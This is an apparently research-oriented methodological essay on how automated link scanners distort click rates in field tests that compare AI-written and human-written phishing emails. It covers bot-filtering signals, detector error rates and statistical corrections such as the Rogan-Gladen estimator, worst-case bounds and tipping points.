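The two accounts are mostly compatible. Adalytics showed that ads had reached bots, and the MRC explained why that alone doesn't prove that the filtered counts were wrong. Settling that question would require tracing the same impressions through to the final counts. The MRC said that the detection companies probably had this information and encouraged them to share it with clients and perhaps the public. Some evidence came from a DoubleVerify customer's log files, which, according to AdExchanger's *Verification providers missed easy to spot bots, says Adalytics*, contained impressions whose reported browser details included HTTP Archive's identifying code.

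DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* called Adalytics' report "inaccurate and misleading". DoubleVerify then sued Adalytics for defamation in Maryland, as ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025) reported in May. On 27 April 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue, according to the legal blog post *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). The surviving claims include defamation and false advertising, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. The judge did not rule on whether the report was accurate.

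### What experiments can borrow

Researchers can adopt the reporting rules almost unchanged. They can write down their filter before the test, say what evidence supports it, record any later changes, and list separately the visits they couldn't judge. They can also report gross and filtered counts for each arm. The results of the invented phishing test, with 1,000 messages sent in each arm, might look like this.

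| Recipients with at least one visit | AI arm | Human arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 120 (12.0%) | 80 (8.0%) | 4.0 points |
| Net, after general filtering | 112 (11.2%) | 78 (7.8%) | 3.4 points |
| Total net, after further analysis | 98 (9.8%) | 75 (7.5%) | 2.3 points |

Filtering removed 22 recipients from the AI arm's count and five from the human arm's. Either software visited the AI arm more often, or the filter rejected more of the people in it. The table doesn't show which, but someone who saw only the last row wouldn't know that filtering had affected the two arms differently. A reader who trusts the industry lists but not the further analysis can use the middle row.

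### Where the standards stop helping

The MRC's rules are meant to keep totals accurate, because advertisers pay for totals. The filtered count above is 173 across both arms. If the filter had removed 13 recipients from the AI arm and 14 from the human arm, the total would be the same, but the difference between the arms would be 4.1 points instead of 2.3. The standard also lets companies report sophisticated invalid traffic only as a campaign total, so that fraudsters can't work out how the filter operates. Researchers who ran both arms as one campaign might therefore never learn how many clicks the filter had removed from each arm.

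The MRC's tolerance for error has the same limitation. The MRC generally treats an error as material once it reaches 5% of reported activity. Nine false clickers among the gross total of 200 would be 4.5%, below the threshold. If all nine were in the AI arm, they would account for 0.9 of the 4.0 points of measured uplift, or more than a fifth. In a test with 102 clickers in one arm and 98 in the other, the same nine could reverse the result.

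The standards also assume that someone may profit from a false count. The MRC tells measurers to trace who earns money from the traffic, to ask whether a business partner could survive without invalid traffic, and to look closely at any site that buys its visitors. In a phishing test on employees, the security company whose scanner opens a link earns nothing from the extra click, and checking its finances would not explain why the scanner opened the links in one message but not those in another. Because the company has no reason to want these visits counted, researchers have less need for secrecy than advertising companies do and can usually publish their exact filtering rules.

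Accreditation shows that a company's methods passed an audit for particular measures and settings. It doesn't provide an error rate or require the company to catch all sophisticated invalid traffic. The rates of invalid traffic that companies report can't substitute for an error rate. PPC Land collected figures from 2026 that range from about 1% of traffic worldwide, from IAS, to 17.62% on LinkedIn, from the click-monitoring company Lunio, partly because the companies count different events and monitor different campaigns. A change in method alone can also change the figures. In July 2025, Google changed how one of its advertising products counts impressions and expected the reported number of invalid impressions to roughly double.

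The MRC requires companies that specialise in detecting invalid traffic to tell customers about their technical limitations and their past experience with false positives. Researchers who buy such a service should ask for this information. However, it will describe the company's experience with advertising traffic, and the company's filter may perform quite differently on emails that pass through one employer's security software.

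## Telling an automated click from a human one

Researchers who want to remove automated clicks have to classify each visit from indirect evidence. The server log records the network address, the declared browser and the time. Researchers can collect more evidence by hiding an extra link in the message or putting a script on the page. Each of these signals is sometimes wrong, usually for reasons researchers can anticipate.

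Classifying visits rather than recipients matters because a filter that discards a recipient over one automated visit to their link may also discard a genuine click from the same person.

### Network address and declared browser

Public records show which organisation holds a network address. Link scanners often run in data centres belonging to security companies or cloud providers, while people mostly connect through an employer, a home internet provider or a mobile network. A request from a security company's address is therefore good evidence of a scan.

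Automated-looking clicks from an address don't prove that all its clicks are automated, because security products can also carry people's traffic. In February 2023 Adobe, which owns the email marketing platform Marketo Engage, began discarding all activity from 16 addresses. They looked automated because each produced about 50,000 clicks a day, all declared the same browser, and the clicks arrived at or before the moment of delivery. But the addresses belonged to an email gateway run by the security company Barracuda, and customers' genuine clicks may also have passed through it. Sreekanth_Reddy (2023), in *Important Update to Filtering bot activity [May 2023]*, announced on Adobe's behalf that it would lift the block on these addresses. Adobe could not recover the three months of discarded activity.

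Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that one address can also represent thousands of people. Mobile carriers, company proxies and private networking services put many users behind a few addresses. They use data from Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic. The median share of requests that Cloudflare classed as automated was 4.8% for addresses shared by a carrier's customers and 4.7% for other addresses, yet website owners restricted the shared addresses three times as often. Researchers would likewise exclude real people if they discarded every busy address, or every data-centre address used by an employer whose staff browse through a proxy.

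Automated traffic can also come from addresses that don't look suspicious. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent several kinds of automated visitor to websites they had built. Some were simple download tools that openly identified themselves. Cloudflare's free bot protection let them through, probably because the requests came from a university's addresses. Others were web agents, AI programs that operate a browser. Two of these ran in the cloud, but their requests usually came from home internet addresses in the United States.

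Checking the browser reported with each click catches programs that identify themselves and some that are poorly disguised. KnowBe4 advises employers to look for outdated browsers and for operating systems that their staff don't use. However, a sandbox can identify itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome.

A script on the page can check the declaration against other details. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits from 20 services that sell fake web traffic. The visits that claimed to come from iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. The researchers' rules for detecting such contradictions also wrongly flagged about 3% of visits from students, probably because some students were experimenting with tools that change the declared browser.

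### Time since delivery, and several links at once

Scans at delivery tend to happen within seconds, while people first have to notice the message. KnowBe4 therefore treats a delivery, open and click within the same minute as a sign that the click was automated.

Someone who is already looking at their inbox can open an email and click a link within a minute. Verizon (2024) puts the median time for users to fall for a phishing email at under 60 seconds. The figure alone doesn't show whether timing starts at delivery or when the person opens the email. If it starts at opening, the click may come hours after delivery. But for recipients who open messages as they arrive, a rule that discards clicks within a minute of delivery could remove a large share of the genuine ones.

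If the timestamps are accurate, a click logged before delivery is automated, since nobody can click a link in a message that hasn't arrived. Researchers should check that the click and delivery clocks agree, and that the delivery time isn't just when the sending platform recorded the delivery. In *Enhancing Bot Filtering Functionality in Marketo* (2026), a customer described apparent bot clicks both before delivery and up to 30 seconds after it. Some automated scans come hours later, so a slow click isn't necessarily human.

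A scanner may open every link in a message within the same second, which a person can hardly do. Adobe's *Filtering Email Bot Activity* (2024) describes a rule that flags two or more opens or clicks by the same recipient in the same email within one second. Customers can widen the window to three seconds. After two months of use, the rule had flagged three to five times as much activity as the industry's bot list, according to Sreekanth_Reddy (2022), in *Filtering email bot activity [September 2022 Release]*. That comparison does not measure how many of the flags are correct.

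Because the rule counts opens as well as clicks, it could wrongly flag a person whose mail program loads the tracking image just as she clicks. A double click could also look like two actions, though Adobe changed the rule in September 2022 to ignore exact duplicates. A phishing email with only one link produces few actions for the rule to count, unless the researchers add a second link.

### Decoy links

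A decoy link is invisible to human readers, but software that extracts links from the message's code still finds it. If each message has its own decoy link, a request for that link shows which message it came from, which network address made the request, and that something other than ordinary reading triggered it.

SoSafe, which runs phishing simulations for employers, hides a link in each email. When something opens that link, SoSafe flags every click on the email from the same network address. Living Security's *How to Identify and Address False Positives on the Phishing Tool* describes a narrower rule that requires repeated visits to the hidden link from the same address and browser within five minutes.

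A scanner that opens only visible links, or only links it flags as suspicious, may never open the hidden decoy link. A security product can also open each link from a different address, so the decoy identifies only one of its visits. Some people may also find the decoy, for example if they read the email as plain text or use a screen reader. If an employee's clicks go through the same gateway that scanned her mail, flagging the gateway's address will discard her click too.

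A visit to the decoy is strong evidence that the visit was automated and weaker evidence that other visits from the same address were. If nothing visits the decoy, researchers learn very little.

### Scripts, pointer movement and scrolling

The simplest scanners download a page's code without running it, so a short script that notifies the server when it runs will distinguish them from a browser. Living Security flags a click when this check fails. The same check would catch chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which Fayolle and colleagues found usually fetch pages with a plain request.

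The script test rules out only the most basic software, because a sandbox can pass it by running a full browser. The sandbox that Boulila and colleagues built to study reported phishing emails does this, and it also gets past commercial bot checks. The test can also miss a person who blocks scripts or closes the page before the notification goes out.

Pointer movement, scrolling and typing can also help tell agents from people. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write in a forum on a test website. The students' pointers moved continuously between clicks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target and their pages scrolled in steps. Three agents averaged between 1 and 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, typing far faster and more evenly than people do.

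*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found instead that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moved the pointer from one click to the next and entered text one character at a time. The studies may have tested different versions of the agents or counted movement differently. Either way, researchers can't assume that a moving pointer belongs to a person.

In an email test, it is worse to assume that a visit with no pointer movement, scrolling or typing is automated than to assume that a visit that has them is human, because many human visits leave almost no behaviour to examine. A phone has no pointer, and someone who realises that the page is fake may close it within a second, without scrolling or typing.

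### The order of events

People usually open a message, click the link and then perhaps fill in a form. A click with no recorded open doesn't fit this sequence, but it can easily be genuine. Outlook blocks images in internet messages by default, according to Microsoft's *Attack simulation training deployment considerations and FAQ*, and a blocked tracking image can leave an open unrecorded.

The recipient's actions just before a visit are often more informative. If someone forwards or replies to one of Microsoft's simulated phishing emails, the company's own link scanner may open the link, and the simulation's results will record a click by that person. Reporting the email can have the same effect. In the forum post *Attack Simulation Training treating reporting junk as clicked message link* (2024), an administrator said the system recorded him as clicking after he marked a simulated email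 as junk. A visit seconds after a report is therefore probably a scan, though some people report a message and then open the link out of curiosity.

A real click can also set off a scan, which may arrive a second or two after the person's own visit. A rule that discards any pair of visits within three seconds of each other would then remove both, and the recipient would appear not to have clicked.

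### Rules, scores and trained classifiers

A fixed rule excludes any visit or recipient that meets a single condition. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, removed 27 people who each had more than 20 opens and clicks in total, and 22 who clicked from several email programs. Anyone can repeat rules like these, and readers can see whom they might exclude. The second rule would remove a person who clicked on her phone and again on her laptop.

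A weighted score lets several weak signals add up. The arithmetic behind it starts with the odds that a visit is automated and multiplies them by a ratio for each signal, which is how much more common the signal is among automated clicks than among human ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for signal 1 × ratio for signal 2

Suppose that 20% of clicks are automated, so the odds before looking at a visit are 1 to 4. If a data-centre address is eight times as common among automated clicks, finding one raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If an unfamiliar operating system is five times as common, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or 91%. (Scoring systems usually add points, which is equivalent if the points are the logarithms of the ratios.)

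The multiplication assumes that the two signals are unrelated among human clicks and among automated ones. But an employee's virtual desktop may account for both the data-centre address and the unfamiliar system. Counting them as separate evidence then overstates the probability that her click was automated. If her employer routes all employees' traffic through a data centre, the address is about as common among human clicks as among automated ones, so its ratio is close to 1 and it should carry almost no weight.

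SoSafe describes a score of this kind that combines the decoy link with click timing, the source of the click and signs that several clicks came from the same actor. Clicks that score above a threshold are filtered out. The description omits the weights, the threshold and the error rates. SoSafe began filtering on 4 March 2026 and estimates that about 8% of clicks on its platform are automated, and that the share is well above 15% at some employers.

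SoSafe tells customers that lower click rates after that date indicate more accurate data, but a filter that removed clicks at random would also lower them. The company also says that its reports now reflect only genuine employee interactions, but on the same page it limits reliable detection to Microsoft's Safe Links. Clicks from other companies' scanners may still be in the reports.

A classifier trained on visits of known origin learns how to combine signals. It can find patterns that nobody would write down as a rule, but it also learns coincidental features of its training examples. Wang and colleagues ran one agent, Atlas, only on a Mac. Two other agents had identical browser details when they ran on that Mac, so a classifier using browser details alone labelled their visits as Atlas. An email filter could make the same kind of mistake if all its examples of human clicks came from the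 IT department's laptops.

### Six visits from an invented log

Staff at the invented employer browse through a company proxy in a data centre. The researchers put a decoy link in each email and a script on the page. Five recipients' links receive six visits in total.

| Visit | Recipient | Time after delivery | Holder of the address | On the page | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | 4 seconds | Security company | No scripts ran | Same address opened the decoy in the same second |
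| 2 | Engineer | 19 seconds | Employer's proxy | Continuous pointer movement | Typed at human speed and submitted the form |
| 3 | Engineer | 21 seconds | Microsoft data centre | Scripts ran, no pointer movement | Two seconds after visit 2 |
| 4 | Sales manager | 41 minutes | Mobile network | Smooth scrolling by touch | Opened the email a minute earlier |
| 5 | Payroll officer | 2 hours | Cloud provider | Scripts ran, pointer jumped to a button | Eight seconds after she reported the email |
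| 6 | Receptionist | 35 seconds | Employer's proxy | Scripts ran, page closed after one second | None |

Visit 1 is automated. The timing, the address, the decoy and the missing scripts all agree.

Visit 2 is human, even though it came quickly and from a data centre. The address is the proxy's, and the behaviour on the page is hard to explain unless a person was there. Visit 3 is almost certainly the scan that her click triggered, and removing it doesn't change the engineer's result.

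Visit 4 is human. Visit 5 is probably a sandbox with a full browser, since it follows the report so closely. If the payroll officer had looked again from her work computer, the request would have come through the proxy.

Visit 6 could be a person who clicked, noticed the strange address and closed the page. It could equally be security software on the receptionist's computer, which would use the same proxy. The sensible label is "unknown", as it would be under the Media Rating Council's rules.

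The raw log shows five clickers among these five recipients. After classification there are two, plus one unknown.

### Sensitivity and specificity

If the researchers had instead discarded every visit within a minute of delivery, they would have removed the scans in visits 1 and 3 but kept the one in visit 5. They would also have discarded the engineer's click, though not the sales manager's.

The sensitivity of a filter is the share of automated clicks it catches, and its specificity is the share of human clicks it keeps. If the classifications above are right, the one-minute rule has a sensitivity of two-thirds and a specificity of one-half, excluding the unknown visit.

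Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine how many of the discarded clicks were human, because that also depends on how common automated clicks are. The table shows the results of applying a filter with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to 200 clicks at each of two employers.

| | Many automated clicks | Few automated clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated clicks | 40 | 10 |
| Human clicks | 160 | 190 |
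| Automated clicks removed | 36 | 9 |
| Human clicks removed | 8 | 9.5 |
| Human share of removed clicks | 18% | 51% |

At the second employer, the filter removes slightly more human clicks than automated ones. An accuracy figure alone would not show this. Even a filter that removed nothing would be 95% accurate there.

In a real test nobody knows which clicks are automated, so researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The most direct way is to create visits of known origin. Venugopalan and colleagues gave each seller of fake traffic a different secret address on their website, and gave another to students. Visits to the sellers' addresses were automated, and visits to the students' address were almost certainly human. Researchers can use the sellers' traffic to measure sensitivity and the students' traffic to measure specificity.

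In an email test, mailboxes that no person reads can supply known automated clicks for checking a filter. Colleagues who agree to click at recorded times can supply known human clicks, provided they use the same phones, proxies and mail programs as the real recipients. A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a filter keeps all 50 of the colleagues' clicks, it could still be discarding up to about 6% of human clicks, at 95% confidence.

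Researchers can also check a random sample of real visits by hand, including visits the filter kept. The reviewer shouldn't know the filter's verdict or which arm the recipient was in. Asking recipients helps, but people forget, and some won't admit to clicking a phishing link.

Researchers can also use a statistical method that doesn't require knowing whether any single visit was automated. They apply two filters to two groups with different shares of automated clicks, such as Gmail users and employees of a bank. In each group, they measure the share of visits flagged by both filters, by only the first and by only the second. This gives six numbers, enough to solve for six unknowns: each filter's sensitivity and specificity, and the automated share in each group.

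The solution is reliable only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes among human clicks and among automated ones, which they won't if both rely on the network address. Each filter must also work equally well in both groups of recipients, which is doubtful here because a bank's scanners probably differ from Gmail's.

### How often bot detectors err

Commercial detectors can do much worse than their advertising. Venugopalan and colleagues tested DataDome, which advertised 99% accuracy, and BotD, which advertised 99.5%. Between September and November 2023 the 20 sellers sent 507,080 automated requests. DataDome missed 44.56% of them and BotD missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.)

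Miss rates varied widely around these averages. DataDome missed under 3% of one seller's traffic and 97% of another's, while BotD's misses ranged from almost none to all. Researchers therefore can't look up a single sensitivity for a detector and apply it to their own test. These sellers were also trying to make their traffic look human, which most link scanners have less reason to do.

Tests from 2026 show similar gaps with AI agents. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and only one of their seven agents failed to complete its tasks. That agent was on Cloudflare's list of known bots, so Cloudflare probably caught it because it identified itself. Fayolle and colleagues tested agents against nine defences, including puzzles meant to tell people from machines. Two of the agents got past all nine when running one particular AI model.

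The researchers' own classifiers did far better. Fayolle and colleagues trained one to identify each visitor as a person or a particular tool. It was right 60% of the time from the network address alone, 93% from browser details, and 99% when it also used details of the encrypted connection. But the human examples all came from two of the researchers' own computers. The result shows that the tools differed from those computers, but gives little indication of how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary employee for a bot.

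Wang and colleagues had a broader human sample, though all of it came from one university. Using behaviour alone, their classifier scored almost 1.0 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On a task that wasn't in its training data, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to at least 0.93. Behaviour on a shopping page is evidently an imperfect guide to behaviour on a booking form, and behaviour on a fake login page may differ from both.

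The behavioural classifier also needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best performance, or one minute when it also used browser details. But a visit to a phishing page may last only a few seconds.

For these reasons, a statement that a field test "used bot detection" is worth little without error rates. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) similarly notes that websites may load a detection script without using it to block anyone. None of these studies measured errors on email link scanners. The closest evidence is still the high miss rate Adalytics found when an advertising tool classified urlscan.io's visits.

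## How automated clicks change an uplift estimate

No filter catches every automated click, so the click rates that researchers compare usually still include some. The resulting error in the uplift estimate depends on how often software clicks the links in each arm.

Let h be the share of recipients in an arm who click for themselves, and b the share whose link software visits at least once. A recipient counts as not having clicked only if neither she nor any software visits her link. Suppose the two are independent, so that software is equally likely to visit the links of people who click and of people who don't. The chance of no visit is then (1 − h)(1 − b), and the click rate in the log, p, is

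p = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − b) = b + (1 − b)h.

In the second version, software registers a click for a share b of recipients whatever they do, so the message can affect the recorded result only for the remaining 1 − b.

### When software visits both arms equally

Let p1, h1 and b1 be the rates in the AI arm, and p0, h0 and b0 those in the human arm. If b is the same in both, it cancels when we subtract one logged rate from the other:

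p1 − p0 = (1 − b)(h1 − h0).

Suppose 4% of people click in the human arm and 10% in the AI arm, and software visits 20% of the links in each. The logged click rates are then 23.2% and 28.0%. The uplift shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, and the ratio between the arms falls from 2.5 to 1.2. The ratio falls proportionally more because automated clicks add a similar amount to both rates. If software visits only 3% of the links, the difference barely changes, from 6 points to 5.8.

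The test also loses power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

recipients. That comes to about 280 per arm without automated clicks and about 1,300 with them. The narrower gap multiplies the requirement by about 1.6. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 3, comes from chance variation, which is larger for rates near 25% than for rates near 5%.

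Despite this shrinkage, the measured uplift can exceed the true one, though researchers sometimes assume it can't. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that shrinkage is a property of the average over many repetitions of a study, and any single result can still be too high by chance. Selecting the significant results makes this worse. If the researchers in the example planned for 280 recipients per arm and didn't expect automated clicks, they would have about a one-in-four chance of a significant result. A significant result in the AI's favour would require a logged gap of about 7.2 points, so it would always overstate the true uplift of 6 points.

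Zhuo and colleagues assumed roughly equal errors across the three versions of one email in their phishing field test. After filtering out automated visits, they saw no reason to expect users affected by security measures to be spread unevenly across the versions. They thought the overall numbers might be off, but the differences would still be worth noting. Random assignment supports their claim about users, but the versions showed the link as a bare web address, a button or a linked phrase, and scanners may treat these differently. The risk was probably modest because the emails were otherwise identical, unlike emails written by AI and by humans. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification* (2008) advises against assuming exactly equal errors unless the facts of the situation logically imply it.

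### When software visits one arm more

Now suppose that 4% of people click in both arms, so the AI has no advantage. Software visits 5% of links in the human arm and 15% in the AI arm, perhaps because the AI's messages came from a newer domain. The log shows 8.8% and 18.4%, an uplift of 9.6 points with no human cause. The general formula separates the two parts:

p1 − p0 = (1 − b1)(h1 − h0) + (1 − h0)(b1 − b0).

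The measured uplift is the sum of two parts. The first is the real uplift, somewhat reduced. The second is the difference in automated clicks between the test groups, which is counted almost in full when few people click.

The error can also hide a real effect. If 10% of people click in the AI arm and 4% in the human-writer arm, but software visits 5% of links in the AI arm and 15% in the human-writer arm, the log shows click rates of 14.5% for the AI and 18.4% for the human writer. The AI's click rate appears 3.9 points lower than the human writer's, although among people it is 6 points higher.

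A larger test makes the false 9.6-point uplift look more precise but doesn't correct it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6 to 12.6 points with 1,000 recipients per arm, and from 9.3 to 9.9 with 100,000.

*Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a similar case in online commerce, an experiment in which the new version of a website loaded slowly in one country. The company's filter recognised bots by how quickly they acted, so it missed more of them in the slower arm.

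### Correcting for automated clicks

Solving the model for h gives a correction:

h = (p − b) / (1 − b).

Applied to the false uplift above, with each arm's own b, it returns 4% for both arms.

Epidemiologists use a more general version, named after the two researchers who published *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease, and worked out the necessary adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it as

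true rate = (positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In a field test, the server log corresponds to the medical test and a human click corresponds to the disease. Sensitivity and specificity here describe the log, not a filter. The log's sensitivity is the share of people who clicked that it records as clickers, and its specificity is the share of people who didn't click that it records as non-clickers. If the log records every human click, its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 1 − b, so the general formula reduces to the simple one. If an employer's network blocks some clicks before they reach the server, the sensitivity may be below 1 and researchers need the general formula.

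The corrected rate can be no more reliable than the estimate of b. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked the test's specificity on only 32 uninfected women, one of whom wrongly tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate based on those 32 women.

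For clicks, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[variance of p + (1 − h)² × variance of b] / (1 − b)².

The earlier test has 1,300 recipients per arm and logged rates of 28.0% and 23.2%. The researchers estimate b from 100 mailboxes per arm that nobody reads, and software visited 20 of them in each arm. The corrected uplift is 6.0 points. If b were known to be exactly 20%, the 95% interval would run from 1.8 to 10.2. Including the uncertainty in both estimates of b widens it to −7.6 to 19.6. Even with 1,000 unread mailboxes per arm, the interval would only just exclude zero, at 0.2 to 11.8.

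If the researchers assume that b is the same in both arms and use a single estimate for both, most of the estimate's error cancels and the interval narrows back to about 1.8 to 10.2. That precision depends on the assumption being correct. Applying a shared b of 10% to the false uplift above gives −1.3% for the human arm and 9.3% for the AI arm. The corrected uplift is 10.7 points, which is further from the true value of zero than the uncorrected 9.6.

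Researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers face the same problem, because the grader makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the Rogan–Gladen correction for such scores. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the effect of sharing one set of error rates between two models. In a test on biology questions, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. Fiedler shows that the correction magnifies any mismatch in error rates by a factor of 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which for clicks is 1 / (1 − b). He recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, and warns that failing to find a difference isn't enough to justify sharing.

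A negative corrected rate, like the −1.3% above, means that the estimate of b is higher than the logged click rate. Unless this is due to chance, the estimate is wrong for that arm. Small calibration samples easily produce such results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

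Researchers can't look up b either. Omeda, which runs email systems for publishers, classed about one click in seven as automated in the last quarter of 2025 and 87.3% in the first quarter of 2026, though the two analyses may cover different mailings or count differently. Another email company, Omnivery, measured 16.6% for consumer mailings in the second quarter of 2026, and 58% once it included visits from automated newsletter archives, according to The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire*. These figures are all shares of clicks, so none of them can be used for b, which is a share of recipients.

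### Worst-case bounds

Researchers often know only that b is below some ceiling, but they can still calculate the range of human click rates that would fit the log. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out such ranges for data in which the share of wrong records is no more than a known λ. They argue that when the data can only narrow a quantity to a range, estimating the range makes more sense than picking a single number inside it.

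Their answer depends on how errors relate to the true values. In what they call contaminated data, errors occur independently of the true values, and the true rate lies between (p − λ)/(1 − λ) and p/(1 − λ). In corrupted data, errors can affect any records, and the true rate lies in the wider range from p − λ to p + λ. Neither range can go below 0 or above 1. Setting b to its maximum in the correction formula gives the lower end of the contaminated range.

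The upper ends of the ranges lie above the logged rate because Horowitz and Manski allow errors to hide clicks as well as create them, while automated visits only create them. If no genuine clicks are missing from the log, the human click rate can't exceed p, which narrows the ranges. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes later work that tightens bounds by restricting the type of error in this way.

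The table applies these ranges to the original invented test, with a ceiling of 5% in each arm. In that test, 12.0% of the AI arm and 8.0% of the human arm appeared to click.

| Assumption about errors | AI arm | Human arm | Uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only add clicks, independent of human clicks | 7.4–12.0% | 3.2–8.0% | −0.6 to 8.8 |
| Only add clicks, any relation to human clicks | 7.0–12.0% | 3.0–8.0% | −1.0 to 9.0 |
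| Add or hide clicks, independent (contaminated) | 7.4–12.6% | 3.2–8.4% | −1.1 to 9.5 |
| Add or hide clicks, any relation (corrupted) | 7.0–17.0% | 3.0–13.0% | −6.0 to 14.0 |

The lowest uplift in each row combines the bottom of the AI arm's range with the top of the human arm's. In the first row, this assumes that software clicked for 5% of people in the AI arm and nobody in the human arm. All four ranges include zero. If the ceiling were 3%, the first row would run from 1.3 to 6.8 points, and the AI would still have an advantage. These ranges don't account for chance variation, which widens them further.

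The difference in automated traffic between the arms matters far more than its overall level. If b were the same in both arms, any value from 0 to 5% would give an uplift between 4.0 and 4.2 points. Showing that software treated the two arms alike is therefore much more useful than lowering the upper limit on b by a point.

*Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) applies Horowitz and Manski's bounds to a randomised trial in which the analyst can see which results are contaminated, but a server log doesn't show which clicks are automated.

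### The tipping point

Readers of a published study often have only the two click rates and no information about b. They can still calculate the tipping point, which is the smallest rate of automated clicks, in the AI arm alone, that would account for the whole measured uplift.

To find it, assume that software visited nobody in the human arm and that people clicked equally often in both arms. The human click rate is then p0 in each, and the AI arm's logged rate is p1 = 1 − (1 − p0)(1 − b). Solving for b gives

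tipping point = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0).

In the invented test, software would have to visit the links of 4.3% of recipients in the AI arm (4.0 / 92) to produce the whole gap. That is about 43 of the 1,000 recipients, three or four of whom would have clicked anyway, leaving 40 extra clickers. Visits to the links of only about 15 recipients would make the result statistically insignificant by bringing the lower end of the confidence interval down to zero.

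If there were also automated visits in the human arm, b1 would have to equal b0 plus the tipping point applied to the remaining recipients. With b0 at 5%, for example, b1 would have to be 5% + 95% × 4.3%, or about 9.1%.

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, offer a similar test for ratios. If the log records every human click, the true ratio of click rates is at least the logged ratio divided by b1/b0, the ratio of software visit rates in the AI and human arms. If software visited the AI arm at most 1.3 times as often as the human arm, the invented test's logged ratio of 1.5 implies a true ratio of at least 1.15, even if neither software rate is known. A large b1/b0 isn't enough to explain a result away, because both rates may be small. If software visited 0.3% of the AI arm and 0.1% of the human arm, b1/b0 would be 3, but the gap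 in click rates would change by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Small uplifts on rare outcomes have the lowest tipping points, however impressive their ratios.

| Human arm | AI arm | Ratio | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 20% |
| 8% | 12% | 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0 | 0.2% |

When the outcome is rare, the tipping point nearly equals the gap in percentage points. In the last row, an AI that doubled the response rate would look the same as a scanner that opened one link in 500.

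Real response rates are often this low. Omeda's *Email Engagement Report* (2026) gives a unique click rate of 1.08% for a quarter in which the company delivered 1.77 billion emails. If AI-written text raised that rate by half, the tipping point would be about 0.5%. Phishing simulations get more clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 campaigns at a large American university, in which staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails. In the campaigns that asked for a password, the submission rate was 2.99%. An AI that raised both rates by half would have a tipping point of 7.1% for clicks but only 1.5% for submissions. The lower figure isn't necessarily worse, because software submits forms much less often than it opens links. A tipping point is of little use unless it is compared with how often software could plausibly produce the same outcome.

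### Where independence fails

The correction formula assumes that software visits people who click and people who don't at the same rate. Suppose the log shows clicks for 28% of recipients, and software visited 20% of all recipients. Under that assumption, 10% of recipients clicked. The true figure would be 8% if software visited only people who didn't click, and 28% if everyone it visited had also clicked. Even if b, the share of recipients visited by software, is measured perfectly, the true figure could be anywhere in that range. The formula's estimate could therefore be too low by as much as 18 percentage points, but too high by at most 2.

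One reason automated visits and human clicks can be dependent is that people's actions trigger some scans. A background scan after a click makes automated visits more common among people who click, whereas scans of reported messages probably make them more common among people who don't. Arternal, a software company, notes that some security tools check links again when the recipient opens the email. A better subject line can then raise the recorded click rate without persuading anyone to click. Suppose 20% of recipients open the human writer's email and 30% open the AI's, 4% of recipients click in each arm, and a tool visits the link for half of those who open. The recorded click rates would be 12% and 17%, a false uplift of 5 percentage points.

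Correcting these rates with the right b for each arm, 10% and 15%, removes nearly all of the false uplift. But the corrected click rates are 2.2% and 2.4%, little more than half the true 4%, because everyone who clicked had also opened the message, which could set off a scan. Researchers who relied on mailboxes that nobody opens would miss these scans and leave the 5-point false uplift in place.

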